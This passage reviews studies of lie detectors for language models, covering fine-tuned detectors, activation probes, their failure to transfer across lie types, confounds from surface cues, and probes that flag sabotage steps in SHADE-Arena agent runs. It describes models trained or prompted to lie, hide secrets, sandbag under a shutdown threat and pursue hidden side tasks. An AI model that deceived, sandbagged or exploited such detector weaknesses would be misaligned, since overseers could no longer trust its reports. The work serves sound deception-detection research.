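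### Fine-tuned lie detectors

In an August 2026 post on Anthropic's alignment blog, Hopkins and colleagues tested transfer with fine-tuned models instead of probes. They collected about 200,000 examples from 12 settings designed to make models lie, and fine-tuned Gemma-3 models to answer whether they had lied. They trained each detector on half of the lie types and tested it on the other half. Training raised AUROC from 0.60 to 0.95 on familiar types, but the detectors reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on new types, barely better than asking the untrained model.

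More varied training data did not help, and most of the improvement came within the first 400 examples. Transfer worked best between settings that looked alike. A detector trained on models that denied being able to draw ASCII art also worked on models that played chess badly on purpose, but detectors trained on factual lies did not transfer to role-play.

Hopkins and colleagues conclude that the detectors had learned the surface form of each setting, and their published examples make this plausible. In the chess example, the lie follows a system prompt with a threat to shut the model down if it plays too well, and the honest answer follows a prompt without the threat. In another setting, the lie follows a question with a star beside a wrong answer. A detector could do well within either setting by detecting the threat or the star.

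Nobody removed those cues and measured the score again, so the evidence is still only that the detectors failed to transfer. Hopkins and colleagues offer other explanations. A model may have no access to the cause of its own answer, so training cannot teach it to report that cause. Some of the responses labelled as lies may also be automatic reactions rather than attempts to mislead. In one setting, where models judge their own earlier messages too kindly, 46% of the labels changed when GPT-5 checked them.

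### Detectors that did transfer

Cooney and colleagues also found that lie detectors performed well on new prompts. They had 31 models answer trivia questions under a system prompt that called for either honesty or lying. They controlled for knowledge by keeping only questions that the model could answer correctly under a neutral prompt, and for topic by using the same questions for honest and lying responses. The 128 test prompts did not overlap with those used for tuning. All four detectors tended to do better on more capable models.

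Cooney and colleagues then trained 13 versions of two Qwen models to hide something, such as a belief about the user's gender, and checked that the models' written reasoning mentioned it. For honest comparison answers, they used questions in the same format about things the model was not hiding, such as the user's age. The table gives medians for the three detectors that do not use the reasoning. Apollo's probe is run on the original answer, the "Did you lie?" probe is run on the model's reply to that question, and the third detector uses the model's answers to 50 unrelated questions. Balanced accuracy averages the share of lies and the share of honest answers classified correctly, so 0.5 is chance.

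| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo's probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| "Did you lie?" probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

This transfer also failed, but less severely than the balanced accuracies suggest. Apollo's probe and the "Did you lie?" probe ranked the trained lies equally well. If scores for lies and honest answers are normally distributed with equal variance, an AUROC of 0.75 corresponds to a balanced accuracy of about 0.68 at the best threshold. The "Did you lie?" probe came close to that, but Apollo's probe did not, because its threshold was set on ordinary chat and fitted the new data badly.

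Cooney and colleagues also gave an ordinary Qwen model the gender secret in its system prompt, without any training. Apollo's probe still performed at chance, so it failed on this kind of lie whether the model had been trained or prompted to tell it. The "Did you lie?" probe had a balanced accuracy of 0.85 on the prompted model, which suggests that fine-tuning caused its lower accuracy on the trained one. A judge that read the models' reasoning had a balanced accuracy of 0.82 on the trained lies, but the researchers had selected lies that were visible in that reasoning.

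Hollinsworth and colleagues got better results on seven of the same models with the larger training set described earlier. They also tested their probes on sabotage, which was further from the training data. AI agents worked on ordinary tasks, some with instructions to complete a hidden side task, and the probes had to find the steps that served the side task. On 14 scenarios from the SHADE-Arena benchmark, the probes' best AUROC was 0.987, against 0.977 for the strongest text monitor that saw only the agent's actions. The comparison may slightly favour the probes, because the text monitors could not see the agent's system prompt, which may affect the activations the probes read.

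The researchers controlled for length and message count in the training data, and their scoring method removed another source of error. After each step, they inserted a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and scored the activations twice, once after "No" and once after "Yes". The final score was the difference between the two, which cancelled the effect of any feature of the conversation that raised both equally.

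The test also included steps taken before the agent started its side task. These came from the same conversations as the sabotage and followed the same instructions, so a probe that detected only the instructions would have flagged them too. Position is harder to rule out as a confound, because the harmful steps came later. The probes had not trained on these conversations, so they could not have learned that late steps were harmful, but if their scores tended to rise over a conversation, that would still have improved their results. Performance kept improving as training data increased, up to the full set of about 153,000 examples, which suggests that some earlier transfer failures came from narrow training data.

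In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025) address the scarcity of real examples of misbehaviour. They trained probes to detect spam and dishonest answers with as few as one positive example. With one to ten positive examples, adding many negative ones raised the average AUROC of the best probes by 0.045 on spam and 0.055 on dishonesty. They kept only examples where the model knew the right answer, which helps separate dishonesty from ignorance but does not control for length or format.

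The study is weak evidence against confounds, because a probe can learn an obvious surface cue from a few examples as easily as it can learn a real signal. When Tyagi and Heimersheim moved the spam probes from emails to text messages, the extra negatives hardly changed the AUROC and slightly lowered recall. Adding many synthetic positives also hurt performance, apparently because the probes began to learn the style of the model that wrote those examples.

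*Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* provides more direct evidence of a transferable signal. It broke the activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct down into principal components, the directions along which they vary most. Probes restricted to a small subset of these components performed almost as well on three new deception datasets as probes trained on those datasets.

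The difficulty is choosing the right components. The researchers had a language model read the texts that scored highest and lowest on each component and judge whether the contrast looked like a general form of deception. For insider trading, training on the components it rated highest closed 78% of the gap between an ordinary transferred probe and one trained on the new data, but for sandbagging it closed only 25%. The ordinary probes had relied heavily on components that seemed to encode surface features of their training data. The study did not match the datasets on length or wording, so the components that transferred could include a cue that the datasets share. Still, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was also one of the five models in the small-model transfer test, so the failure of ordinary probes in that test does not mean that its activations lacked a transferable signal.
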